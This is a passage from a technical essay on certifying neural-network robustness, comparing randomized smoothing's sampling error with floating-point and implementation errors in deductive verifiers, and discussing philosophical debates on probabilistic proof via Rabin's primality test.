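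Voráček describes two ways to build one. The first recalculates the bound only when the number of draws reaches a power of two, with a smaller error probability each time. The error probability at 2ᵏ draws is α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the sampling lasts. At 131,072 (2¹⁷) draws, it is α/306, or about three in a million. After a unanimous vote, the largest radius is then about 3.7σ, compared with 3.9σ for an ordinary bound planned for that number of draws.

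The second method uses imaginary gamblers, one for each possible value p of the true vote share. Each gambler starts with one coin and, before each vote, splits everything it has between "the next copy gets the leading label" and "it does not", based on the votes seen so far. The odds would be fair if the true share were p. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler ever reaches 1/α coins is at most α. The program therefore rules out p as soon as its gambler has 1/α coins.

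If α = 0.001 and every vote agrees, the gambler for p = 0.5 has 1 coin after one vote, 1.5 after two, 2.5 after three and about 1,270 after thirteen. This exceeds 1/α = 1,000, so thirteen votes rule out a share of one half. A test with a fixed number of draws would need ten, so being able to stop at any time requires three extra votes.

Voráček tested both methods on CIFAR-10 against an earlier method by Horváth's group. That method tries up to four fixed sample sizes in turn, each with a quarter of the error budget. The table gives the average number of draws needed to decide whether an image can be certified at a given radius.

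| ℓ2 radius | Betting | Powers of two | Four fixed sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 531 | 635 | 1,976 |
| 1.25 | 2,169 | 2,557 | 3,593 |
| 2 | 2,130 | 2,670 | 4,623 |

All of these counts are far below the usual 100,000, but they are for answering a yes-or-no question about a radius chosen in advance. Measuring the vote share precisely still takes many draws. Both of Voráček's methods needed nearly 200,000 on average to narrow the interval for it to a width of 0.01 at 99.9% confidence. Images close to the threshold also take far more draws than the average.

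Recent papers differ in how they guard against these mistakes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (fingerprints for recognising altered copies of an image), keeps the two-stage procedure of CERTIFY, with separate samples for choosing the label and for certifying it. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) requires the user to fix the stopping rule before sampling, and either to fix the event to be certified in advance or to use bounds that cover all the candidate events simultaneously. Both papers' procedures are sound if the user follows them, but a reader can't tell from the final certificate alone whether the user did.

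### The price of a smaller α

The force of Hu and colleagues' objection to false certificates depends on what it costs to make them rarer. With 100,000 draws, the limit on the radius, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), falls slowly as α shrinks:

| Error level α | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.8σ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.6σ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.5σ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 3.3σ |

Lowering the failure probability α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ reduces the largest certifiable radius by about 7%. The loss is smaller when the vote is less lopsided. In the worked example, with 99,000 votes out of 100,000 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 1.145 to 1.128. Also tripling the number of draws n keeps the largest radius at 3.8σ, because α^(1/n) depends only on the ratio of ln α to n.

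Lowering α takes far fewer extra draws than lowering the limit on a violation rate, because the program only has to estimate a vote share, not observe an event as rare as α. A large error in that estimate becomes extremely unlikely as the draws accumulate.

A car that certifies ten images a second at α = 0.001 could issue up to 36 false certificates an hour, which is too many for a safety system. Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement for flight software, less than one failure in a billion hours. If every false certificate counts as a failure, the car would need an error level of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to meet it. At that level, 100,000 draws per image could still certify a radius of 3.4σ. The car would have to run its network a million times a second, which is an objection to the amount of computation smoothing needs rather than to its error rate.

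A small α also removes most of the objection about persistent attackers. At 10⁻⁹, submitting the same image 1,000 times gives at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false certificate, instead of 63%, and a million attempts give at most one in a thousand. These limits hold only if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance. Zargarbashi and colleagues state this condition explicitly for their own method, in which the system draws fresh noise for each query after the attacker has chosen the altered image. An attacker who knew the noise could look for an image on which those draws gave a misleading vote, and α would no longer limit the error.

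A user of smoothing can reduce the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate to one in a billion by accepting a slightly smaller radius or tripling the computation. Sampling error therefore disqualifies smoothing only for someone who requires that chance to be exactly zero. At levels such as 10⁻²⁰, a fault in the random number generator or the code is a more likely cause of false certificates than an unlucky sample, and α does not account for such faults.

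### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some recent certificates have an error level that looks like smoothing's α but holds only on average over future images. The 5% limit on false approvals in Zargarbashi and colleagues' faster test is one example.

Like the α of CERTIFY, their limit applies to all images, not only the approved ones. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, the test approves 29% of images at a radius of 0.5. If false approvals reached the limit of 5% of all images, about one approval in six would be false. The measured rate was 0.26% of all images, or about one approval in 110.

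The average is also taken over the random choice of calibration images, so a user who draws an unrepresentative set can get a false-approval rate above the limit. In one test, with a vision transformer at radius 0, the rate was 5.79%. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that the excess should shrink as the calibration set grows. They also assume that the images, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker who can choose which scenes reach the system breaks this assumption, whereas CERTIFY's guarantee does not depend on where the images come from.

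A small error level also requires far more calibration images here. The calibration rule adds one imaginary error to those observed, so with n calibration images it cannot certify a rate below 1/(n + 1). The level used must also be stricter than α, to allow for an attack's possible effect on the approval rate. With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the stricter level is about 0.4% at radius 0.5, which takes at least 244 images. At radius 0.75 it is 0.08%, which takes about 1,200. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500, which probably explains why they report no result for the basic method at 0.75. Lowering α to 0.001 at radius 0.5 would take about 46,000 images.

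Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a combined system that runs the full smoothing certificate whenever the faster test rejects an image. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, it certifies 72.35% of images with an average of 829 runs of the network per image, while smoothing alone certifies 70.06% with 2,000 runs. The extra 2.29 percentage points equal the measured false-approval rate, so that rate seems to count every approval that full smoothing would have refused, and some of those images may be robust. But no smoothing certificate supports any of the additional approvals, and the combined system still has only an average guarantee. The researchers suggest using their method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large data sets and monitoring robustness.

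### What to report

Much of the dispute over sampling error persists because papers usually report results at a single error level, most often 0.001, and readers have to guess how much a stricter level would lower certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues are an exception, since they varied the error level α for one ImageNet classifier. If every paper on smoothing gave its main results at both 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹, readers could see the difference. If accuracy fell by a percentage point or less, sampling error would be a poor reason to prefer a deductive certificate for that network, while a large drop would support Hu and colleagues.

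A useful report would also include:

- whether the error level applies to each input, to the whole set of certificates or only on average
- the number of draws, or the stopping rule and the confidence sequence that allows for it
- every run, including abstentions, reruns and noise levels that the final table leaves out
- the share of inputs certified at each radius, from which readers can calculate the limit α/C on the share of false certificates

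Easwaran observes that a probabilistic argument convinces readers only if they know that the supposedly random steps were random. A developer can help by choosing the test images first, then drawing the seed (the number that starts the random number generator) from a public source and publishing it. Anyone could then repeat the run and confirm that the developer did not try many seeds and keep the best.

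An auditor could also test the error level itself by comparing the developer's lower bound on the vote for each of 10,000 images with an estimate from a much larger, independent sample. At α = 0.001, about 10 of the bounds should be too high. If 30 were too high, that would be strong evidence of a bug, a poor random number generator or selective reporting.

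## Whether deductive certificates can be wrong in practice

A deductive certificate has no error level α, but it can still be wrong in practice. The verifier may use inexact arithmetic or contain a bug. The network as it runs on particular hardware and software may also differ from the function over real numbers that the proof is about. Any of these faults can lead to a false certificate, and usually nobody can estimate their probability.

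### Rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits (53 in double precision and 24 in single precision). The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 digits, so in double precision the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. The computer therefore gets 0 if it evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, but gets the correct answer, 1, if it does the subtraction first, as in 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

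A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. On parallel processors, the order can change from one run to the next. Rounding errors are usually tiny, since a single-precision operation is off by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. They can change a label only if the two highest scores are nearly equal, or if large numbers cancel as they do in the example.

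### The verifier's own arithmetic

Bound propagation can account for rounding error by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, this gives a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2 after the addition and from 0 to 2 after the subtraction. The final range is wide, but it contains the correct answer, 1.

Verifiers that rely on a general-purpose optimiser are harder to protect. In 2021, Zombori's group exploited numerical errors in an MILP solver to fool a verifier that was supposed to be sound and complete. When Szász and colleagues tried the attack on a range of verifiers, it fooled three that use optimisation (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly) but none that rely on bound propagation alone. Jia and Rinard also obtained false certificates in 2021, with an attack that works when the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precisions.

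Such errors are especially likely to matter when a user searches for the largest radius that a complete verifier will certify. At that radius the smallest margin in the ball is close to zero, so even a tiny error can change the verdict.

### The deployed network

Careful rounding ensures only that a certificate is correct for the real-valued function. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the real-valued output, and practically sound if they always contain the output of the deployed network. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound.

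Suppose the deployed network computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right and gets 0, while the verifier does the subtraction first and gets exactly 1. The verifier doesn't round at any step, so its range contains only 1. That range is correct for the real-valued sum but excludes the deployed network's output. Higher precision wouldn't help, because the verifier would still get 1.

If the deployed network always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier can follow the same order, precision and rounding rules, and the range it computes (0 to 2 in the example) will contain the deployed output. If the order varies, this approach requires finding the order that gives the lowest output. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

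Researchers tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups, including three versions of β-CROWN, a component of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. They built the test networks to classify images normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. All ten set-ups missed the faults that depended on precision. Of the three faults that depended on the order of addition, all ten set-ups caught the easiest and none caught the hardest. Four caught the intermediate one, which the researchers attributed to luck. Changing the batch size from 1 to 10 raised one network's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. However, the hardest fault never appeared in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

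These tests show that a proof may fail to protect a user from a malicious supplier of weights. They don't show how often rounding causes false certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides better evidence on that. Murray examined a certifier from Tobler's group that computes Lipschitz certificates in exact fractions. Its developers had also formally verified it, using a proof-checking program to prove its code correct. Any false certificates should therefore come from the deployed network.

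On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray readily found false certificates at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on roughly 22,000 certified test images found none. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times while the networks' outputs in exact arithmetic barely changed. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the attack refuted 24 of the certificates. It also refuted 2.5% of the certificates for a clothing classifier and 7.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The true shares could be higher, because an attack can miss counterexamples.

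Rounding therefore seems to be a small risk for a developer who certifies their own ordinary single-precision network. It is a more serious risk for a regulator or customer who receives the weights from someone with a reason to cheat.

### Wrong answers in competition

VNN-COMP penalizes wrong answers by 150 points and provides a public record of verifiers' mistakes. The table gives the 2025 regular-track results from Kaulen and colleagues. It leaves out SobolBox, whose developer does not claim that its proofs are sound.

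| Tool | Instances settled | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

The wrong answers include reported violations without a valid counterexample. NNV's record is hard to interpret because one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

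The organisers calculated the last column because some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another, even though nobody had designed the networks to mislead a verifier. The tolerance added 51 wrong answers across four tools, and each tool lost as many accepted proofs as it gained wrong answers.

Those 51 proofs may still be correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can hold exactly yet fail when the organisers check it with a small tolerance. In 2026 the organisers therefore let a counterexample count against another tool's proof only if it broke the property exactly when the network was run on one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output missed the required condition by up to 0.0001 still earned points but did not count against a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a machine does the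 arithmetic.

Some mistakes are ordinary bugs. Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, submitted invalid counterexamples because of a late bug. A verifier can also parse a property incorrectly and then produce a valid proof of a different property. Until 2026, the competition's format for writing properties had no precise syntax, and each team wrote its own parser, so the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The new version of the format has a formal grammar and shared parsing software.

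α,β-CROWN produced 1,493 proofs in 2025, and none was shown to be false. Even if these proofs were a random sample and every false one had come to light, this would establish with 99.9% confidence only that fewer than about 0.46% of the tool's proofs are false. Some false proofs could also have gone unnoticed because no other tool found a counterexample.

Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, in which every instance has a counterexample, and made some of the counterexamples hard for standard attacks to find. A verifier that claims to prove one of these properties probably has a bug. The benchmark built from logical formulas also has known answers, half of them "true" and half "false". By contrast, the vision-transformer benchmark contains few counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

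Developers can also test the bounds a verifier calculates for values inside the network. ACT, another 2026 entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that these values stay within the bounds. A value outside its bounds means the verifier has a fault, but passing the test does not prove that the bounds are right.

### Checkers, verified certifiers and fixed-point networks

One remedy for bugs is to have the verifier write out its proof for a small, independent program to check. Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking it. In the toy network, the verifier had to find the slope 0.4 for the line below ReLU(x). A checker given this slope only has to confirm, using exact fractions, that the two lines bound the ReLUs and add up to 0.1. For branch-and-bound, the verifier would record a similar calculation for each piece, and the checker would also confirm that the pieces cover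 the whole ball.

A bug in the search could then produce a false certificate only if the checker had a fault too. But the proof grows with the number of pieces, so a run that ends with a million pieces leaves a million calculations to store and check. Even a carefully checked proof about the real-valued function does not cover the deployed network. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring proofs from VNN-COMP entrants as a longer-term goal.

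A second option is to verify the certifier itself, as Tobler's group did. This is practical for Lipschitz certificates because the certifier is a small program. But computing with exact fractions is slow, and bounding how much the first layer alone of the CIFAR-10 network can stretch a vector took tens of hours. Murray's counterexamples show that the certificates can still be false for the deployed network.

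Szász and colleagues mention that fixed-point arithmetic could close that gap. A fixed-point network stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, as long as the total does not exceed the largest number the hardware can hold. Multiplication can still require rounding, but the error has a known limit. But the owner has to convert the network and then certify the converted version, whose coarser weights may make it less accurate.

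### A certificate for floating-point networks

Murray also presents a method that certifies the floating-point network directly. The usual Lipschitz argument fails for such a network because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. The method therefore uses the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued network and bounds the rounding errors separately.

Let G be the gap between the computed scores of the leading label and a rival at x, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for the real-valued gap. Let E₁ limit the rounding error in the gap at x, and let E₂ limit it at every point in the ball of radius r. The real-valued gap at x is at least G − E₁. Moving to another point in the ball can reduce it by at most K·r, and rounding at the new point can take away at most another E₂. The leading label therefore stays ahead of that rival throughout the ball if

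G − E₁ − K·r − E₂ > 0.

The program checks this for every rival. The rounding limits hold for any order of addition, so the program doesn't need to find the worst order, a step that Szász and colleagues feared would take too much computation. Covering every order makes the limits looser, so the method certifies fewer inputs. The table shows the share of test inputs certified, whether or not the network labels them correctly.

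| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Real-valued network | Floating-point network | Floating-point, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

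For the last column, the program also runs the network in double precision and uses the results to tighten the rounding limits. The loss on CIFAR-10 is still large. The limits grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses little.

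Certification takes milliseconds per input, and the slow calculation for the CIFAR-10 network now takes 19.5 seconds. The method rejected every false certificate Murray had found. ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding, certifies almost nothing in single precision on four of the five image networks Murray tried.

So far the method covers only fairly small networks with fully connected layers. It certifies nothing in half precision, which many systems use to save memory and time. A proof-checking program has checked the theory, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, so a bug in that code could still produce a false certificate.

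### Rounding and random numbers in smoothing

Smoothing has a similar problem, because its theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, which a computer can't produce. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) gives an example in which the input is a single brightness value. The base classifier uses traces of rounding to estimate whether a noisy value could have come from 210/255. With 100,000 draws and α = 0.001, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the smoothed classifier returns a different label at 0, which is 0.82 away. More draws would not help, because the error does not come from sampling.

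The theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of a nearby image. In floating-point arithmetic, some noisy values can be reached from one starting value but not from another, and these differences add up over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. For a typical image, Voráček and Hein can find a second image that differs by at most two brightness steps in any value. A noisy copy of the first then has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. The vote at one image therefore gives almost no information about the vote at the other, unless the classifier ignores the traces left by rounding.

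Floating-point rounding errors probably have little effect on certificates for ordinary networks, but a dishonest developer could exploit them. Voráček and Hein prove that a classifier can have 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, divided into two classes, even though every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

The noise is also only approximately Gaussian. Software usually computes a sequence of pseudo-random numbers from a seed, then uses floating-point arithmetic to convert them into noise. Nobody knows the exact distribution that results, so the stated α does not strictly apply.

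The published repair rounds each noisy value to a whole brightness step before the network receives it. The program calculates the probability of each whole-step change to high precision and uses 64-bit random integers to choose between them. It never adds Gaussian noise to the image, which removes the rounding traces. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that even one value differs from a correct draw is below 4 in a million, and a program can detect the doubtful draws and count them against the certificate.

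The repair hardly changes the results on ordinary networks. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it. In the one-value example, the repair reduces the certified radius from 1.26 to 0.6, so the certified region no longer reaches the point with the other label.

The extra computing time is negligible if the program reuses one set of noise for all images. With 10,000 fresh draws for each image, the time per ImageNet image rises from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Reusing noise is fine for a fixed set of test images, but a system under attack needs fresh noise.

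The repaired method still assumes a source of fair coin tosses, which a pseudo-random generator only imitates. But rounding inside the network cannot invalidate its certificates, as it can with most deductive certificates. The smoothing theorem allows the base classifier to be any function, even a random one, provided that its output does not depend on earlier inputs or outputs, and the program counts the votes of the network as it actually runs, rounding included. This holds only if the manufacturer certifies and deploys the network on the same hardware and software with the same settings, so a certificate computed in a data centre may not apply to the chip in a car.

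### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general argument about the limits of proof in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished a program as an abstract object from a program running on a physical machine. The abstract program follows its rules by definition, so a mathematician can prove what it will output. A physical machine follows the rules only if its circuits work as intended, which people can learn only from experience. A proof therefore shows what the machine will do only if the machine behaves like the abstract program.

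Szász and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even when the hardware works correctly, because the proof is about real numbers and the processor uses floating-point arithmetic.

Defenders of verification can reply that a better proof can rely on a weaker assumption. Murray's theorem, for example, assumes that each operation rounds as the floating-point standard requires, and Murray tested the software for this. That assumption is much easier to test than a general claim that the network behaves like its real-valued version. But a proof will always have to assume something about the machine, such as that no fault corrupts its memory.

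Fetzer's argument applies equally to smoothing, whose theorem and confidence bound are also proofs about abstract objects, so it is no reason to prefer smoothing to deduction. But it does count against the view of Hu and colleagues that deduction can meet a demand for absolute guarantees. A deductive proof removes sampling error, but the machine or the software may still not match the proof.

### Comparing sampling error with implementation error

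Implementation errors can make either kind of certificate false, and their probability usually has no stated limit. Statistical certificates can also be false through sampling error, which has a probability of at most α. Suppose implementation errors give each kind a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. At α = 0.001, the statistical certificate's total risk is up to 11 in 10,000, so the deductive certificate is clearly safer. At α = 10⁻⁹, the two risks are almost identical, and the choice should depend on which implementation is more reliable.

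It isn't obvious which kind of certificate is least likely to be wrong in practice. A smoothing program is short and does not need to analyse the network's layers, but it depends on its random numbers. A branch-and-bound verifier is a large program that must handle every kind of layer correctly. A Lipschitz certifier is small and uses no random numbers, but works only for networks whose Lipschitz constant is small enough to be useful. Implementation errors can also be worse than sampling errors, because a bug may give the same false certificate on every run, and an attacker who finds it can keep using it.

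Tests on problems with known answers would help settle the question. If a verifier attempted 6,905 randomly chosen instances with hidden counterexamples and never claimed a proof, we could say with 99.9% confidence that it falsely certifies fewer than one in 1,000 instances of that kind. For smoothing, an auditor could use linear classifiers, whose true radius is easy to calculate, and compare the rate of false certificates with α.

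These tests would not cover differences between machines. To test those, researchers could certify a large number of ordinarily trained networks, run them on many processors at different precisions and batch sizes, and attack them within the certified radii. Murray's search covered only three fully connected networks and one way of running them. If a much broader search found false certificates at the usual radii, even honest developers would need proofs about the deployed network. If it found none among hundreds of thousands of certificates, the main remaining concern would be weights from a supplier the user can't trust.

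## Whether a small chance of error is compatible with proof or knowledge

A user of smoothing can make sampling error less likely than a bug in a verifier. Some people would still object that a result from random samples is not a proof, or that it cannot give anyone knowledge. Philosophers have debated both points since the 1990s, mainly by asking whether a random test can establish that a number is prime. They do not discuss neural networks, so applying their arguments to certificates goes beyond their stated views.

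### Rabin's primality test

A whole number above 1 is prime if it is divisible only by 1 and itself, and composite otherwise. Trial division tests whether n is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to √n, which takes far too long for the numbers with hundreds of digits that cryptographers need.

In 1980 Michael Rabin published a much faster test, based on a property that Gary Miller had identified. The test picks a random number b below n and checks whether b is a witness, meaning that b meets a condition that no such number can meet if n is prime. A single witness proves that n is composite, although it does not give a factor.

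If 91 were prime, dividing b⁴⁵ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1 or 90 for every b from 1 to 90. This is because b⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1, and the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime n are 1 and n − 1. Any b that leaves a different remainder is therefore a witness that 91 is not prime. For b = 2 the remainder is 57, so 2 is a witness and 91 is composite (7 × 13). For b = 10 the remainder is 90, so 10 is not a witness. Of the 90 possible values of b, 72 are witnesses and 18 are not.

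Rabin proved that if n is composite, at least three-quarters of the candidates are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes k independent rounds with probability at most 1/4ᵏ. Five rounds bring this bound below one in a thousand, the usual error level of a smoothing certificate, and fifteen bring it below one in a billion.

Philosophers call such a result a probabilistic proof. Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* defines having a probabilistic proof as having a "yes" to a mathematical question, returned by a random procedure, that could be wrong, together with a bound on the chance of error. A smoothing certificate fits this definition because "g keeps its label within distance R of x" is a mathematical claim about a fixed function.

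### Fallis's challenge

Mathematicians use Rabin's test to find primes for encryption and to choose numbers to test by slower methods. But they don't accept that passing the test establishes that a number is prime, and a number enters the list of the largest known primes only with a deductive proof. The mathematician David Harel joked that probabilistic algorithms are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but not for mathematical truth. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, quotes the remark and asks what goal is served by requiring deductive proof.

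Certainty doesn't distinguish accepted proofs from Rabin's test, because accepted proofs don't provide it either. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, runs to about 10,000 pages in hundreds of publications, and no one person has followed all of it. Easwaran, who disagrees with Fallis's conclusion, grants that this proof almost certainly contains some invalid steps. If the required level of certainty is low enough for this proof to qualify, Rabin's test with enough rounds also qualifies.

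Fallis argues that the random test can be more reliable than trial division because it needs far fewer calculations, which leaves fewer chances for error. For a 20-digit number, trial division can take up to 10 billion divisions, while 25 rounds of Rabin's test take a few thousand multiplications. This comparison needs qualifying, because a slip in one division makes a composite number look prime only if it happens at a true divisor, and 91 has just one between 1 and its square root. Fallis's argument is stronger for faults that affect every later calculation, such as a corrupted copy of the number being tested in the computer's memory, because a longer run leaves more time for one to occur.

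A defender of deduction could claim only that a proof makes its conclusion certain if nobody made a mistake. Published proofs often don't provide even this guarantee, because they leave out steps. For example, when Gödel first published his second incompleteness theorem, he relied on the claim that a formal system could reproduce his proof of the first, but he did not carry this out in full. Fallis accepts that a wish for methods that cannot fail in principle would explain why mathematicians reject random tests, but he finds this explanation unsatisfying because it identifies no practical benefit to mathematicians.

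It is also unclear whether deduction makes errors easier to correct later. Two groups of topologists once produced proofs of contradictory results, and careful study of both proofs revealed no mistake. By contrast, someone who doubts a run of Rabin's primality test can draw more random numbers, and if n is composite, they will probably find a witness very quickly.

Fallis (1998) put some probabilistic methods on a par with conventional proofs in *More on probabilistic proof*, a message to a mailing list. In another message, *more on probabilistic proofs*, he was inclined to say that results confirmed by such methods belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field.

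His challenge also applies to Hu and colleagues' demand for absolute guarantees. A deductive certificate excludes error only if the verifier and the machine it runs on work as intended. If a bug is more likely than an unlucky sample, someone who insists on deduction has to explain what the guarantee adds in practice.

### Easwaran's reply

Easwaran accepts Fallis's objections for the sake of argument and proposes a different goal, transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without trusting whoever wrote them. A long deductive proof meets this standard because a reader can check each inference, and a proof with gaps also meets it if the steps given are enough to convince experts.

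The reported calculations from Rabin's test are not enough to show a reader that a number is probably prime. Suppose an author reports that 91 passed five rounds with the numbers 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. A reader who checks the five calculations will find them correct, since none of these numbers is a witness, yet 91 is composite. The calculations are evidence of primality only if the author picked the numbers at random, and the reader has to take the author's word for that. A large composite number can have enough non-witnesses to fill a list as long as the author likes, even if they are a small share of the candidates.

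Using a standard list of candidates, such as successive digits of π, would stop authors from choosing their own. But an author who needs only some prime from a large set could then search for a composite n that passes with that list. Easwaran concludes that no fixed list would work for every purpose.

Transferability benefits a community more than an individual. A mathematician working alone can trust her own random draws, but a community that publishes only transferable proofs can keep checking its past results without having to rely on anyone's authority. Easwaran claims only that mathematicians do insist on transferability. He leaves open whether they should, since the natural sciences do well with experiments that readers can repeat but cannot verify just by reading about them.

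### Objections to transferability

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that the standard is either too strict or unfair. If every reader must reconstruct the same argument as the author, ordinary proofs fail the standard. For example, a paper might state without comment that 3/10 is less than 4/13, which one reader would check by cross-multiplying and another by comparing decimals.

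Under a rule that readers may fill gaps in their own way but must be convinced merely by considering the text, they may not run random trials. Jackson objects that this assumes deduction is superior, which is the point in dispute. He regards the author's list of random numbers as a historical detail, not part of the mathematics. In his view, the author passes on a claim and a method for testing it, which any reader can apply without relying on authority.

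Letting readers draw fresh numbers is a good answer to the complaint that they have to trust the author, but it does less to show that the two kinds of argument are alike. A reader who does this is convinced by her own draws, which she can't pass on any more than the author could. Every new sceptic therefore has to start again, while a single written proof works for all of them.

Hamami notes that Fallis has also criticised the proposal. Fallis conceded that the goals of the mathematical community matter as well as those of individuals, but argued that the collective goals that transferability promotes do not explain a complete ban on random tests.

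D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, points out that mathematicians often accept proofs with serious mistakes, provided that experts could repair them with existing methods. Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but he still received full credit for the proof. Such a proof is not transferable, because an expert could not become convinced by it as written. D'Alessandro therefore keeps only the part of Easwaran's standard that requires a competent reader to be able to check every step. Rabin's test still fails this weaker standard, because no one can check from the page that a number was drawn at random.

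### Handing a certificate to a sceptic

The same distinctions apply when a supplier has to convince a regulator that a network is robust around some image. Suppose the supplier uses smoothing and hands over the network, the seed for the noise and all 100,000 votes. The regulator can regenerate the noise and confirm every vote, but cannot tell whether the supplier tried many seeds before choosing this one.

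Drawing the seed from a public source after fixing the test images solves only part of the problem. A supplier who knew the noise in advance could still train the base classifier to return the right label on exactly those 100,000 noisy copies, just as someone could choose n to suit a standard list. To prevent this, the supplier must also fix the weights before the seed is drawn, for instance by publishing a digital fingerprint of them.

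Jackson proposes a simpler remedy: the regulator can ignore the log, draw fresh noise and run the certification program again. The regulator chooses the new certificate's error level, which doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty as long as the program also blocks the rounding tricks that Voráček and Hein describe. The rerun need not take long if the regulator fixes the radius in advance and uses Voráček's betting method, which can stop as soon as the result is clear.

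A solver that prints only "verified" gives the regulator less to check than a smoothing log does, because it shows no steps. The regulator can rerun the solver, which may take hours, but a program with a bug is likely to make the same mistake again. By contrast, a second smoothing run uses an independent sample. Easwaran considers computer proofs transferable in principle, because a reader can study the code and see that it does what the author says, but he also calls them a borderline case. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture that relied on computer calculations, the *Annals* eventually accepted only the part that did not rely on them. Few regulators could confirm by reading the code that a large branch-and-bound verifier is sound.

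A certificate with a checkable proof, such as the linear bounds for the toy network, is transferable because anyone can confirm it, no matter who found it. A Lipschitz certificate can be almost as easy to check. If the layers are orthogonal, the regulator can multiply each matrix by its transpose to confirm that it preserves lengths (up to rounding), then run the network once to calculate the radius.

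A branch-and-bound proof may consist of a million pieces. A regulator who checked 6,905 of them at random and found no fault could be 99.9% confident that fewer than one piece in a thousand is faulty. Nearly 1,000 pieces could still be faulty, and any of them could contain a counterexample. Spot checks therefore give only statistical evidence that the proof is correct, and a program has to check every piece to keep the guarantee deductive.

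There is reason to check certificates more strictly than published theorems. In a survey of mathematics journal editors that D'Alessandro cites, about half thought that referees need not check all of a paper's arguments in detail. He defends this lighter checking on the grounds that others will re-examine and rework any result that turns out to matter. But certificates come in batches of thousands, and probably nobody will look at a particular one again until something goes wrong.

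### Lottery propositions

Even a regulator who draws the noise personally might wonder whether the result amounts to knowledge. Hamami argues that a random test cannot give knowledge, because it would also give knowledge of something that most philosophers agree nobody has. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a person knows that n is prime solely because n passed k rounds of Rabin's test.
2. She also knows that a prime has no witnesses.
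3. By deduction, she therefore knows of every number b below n that it is not a witness.
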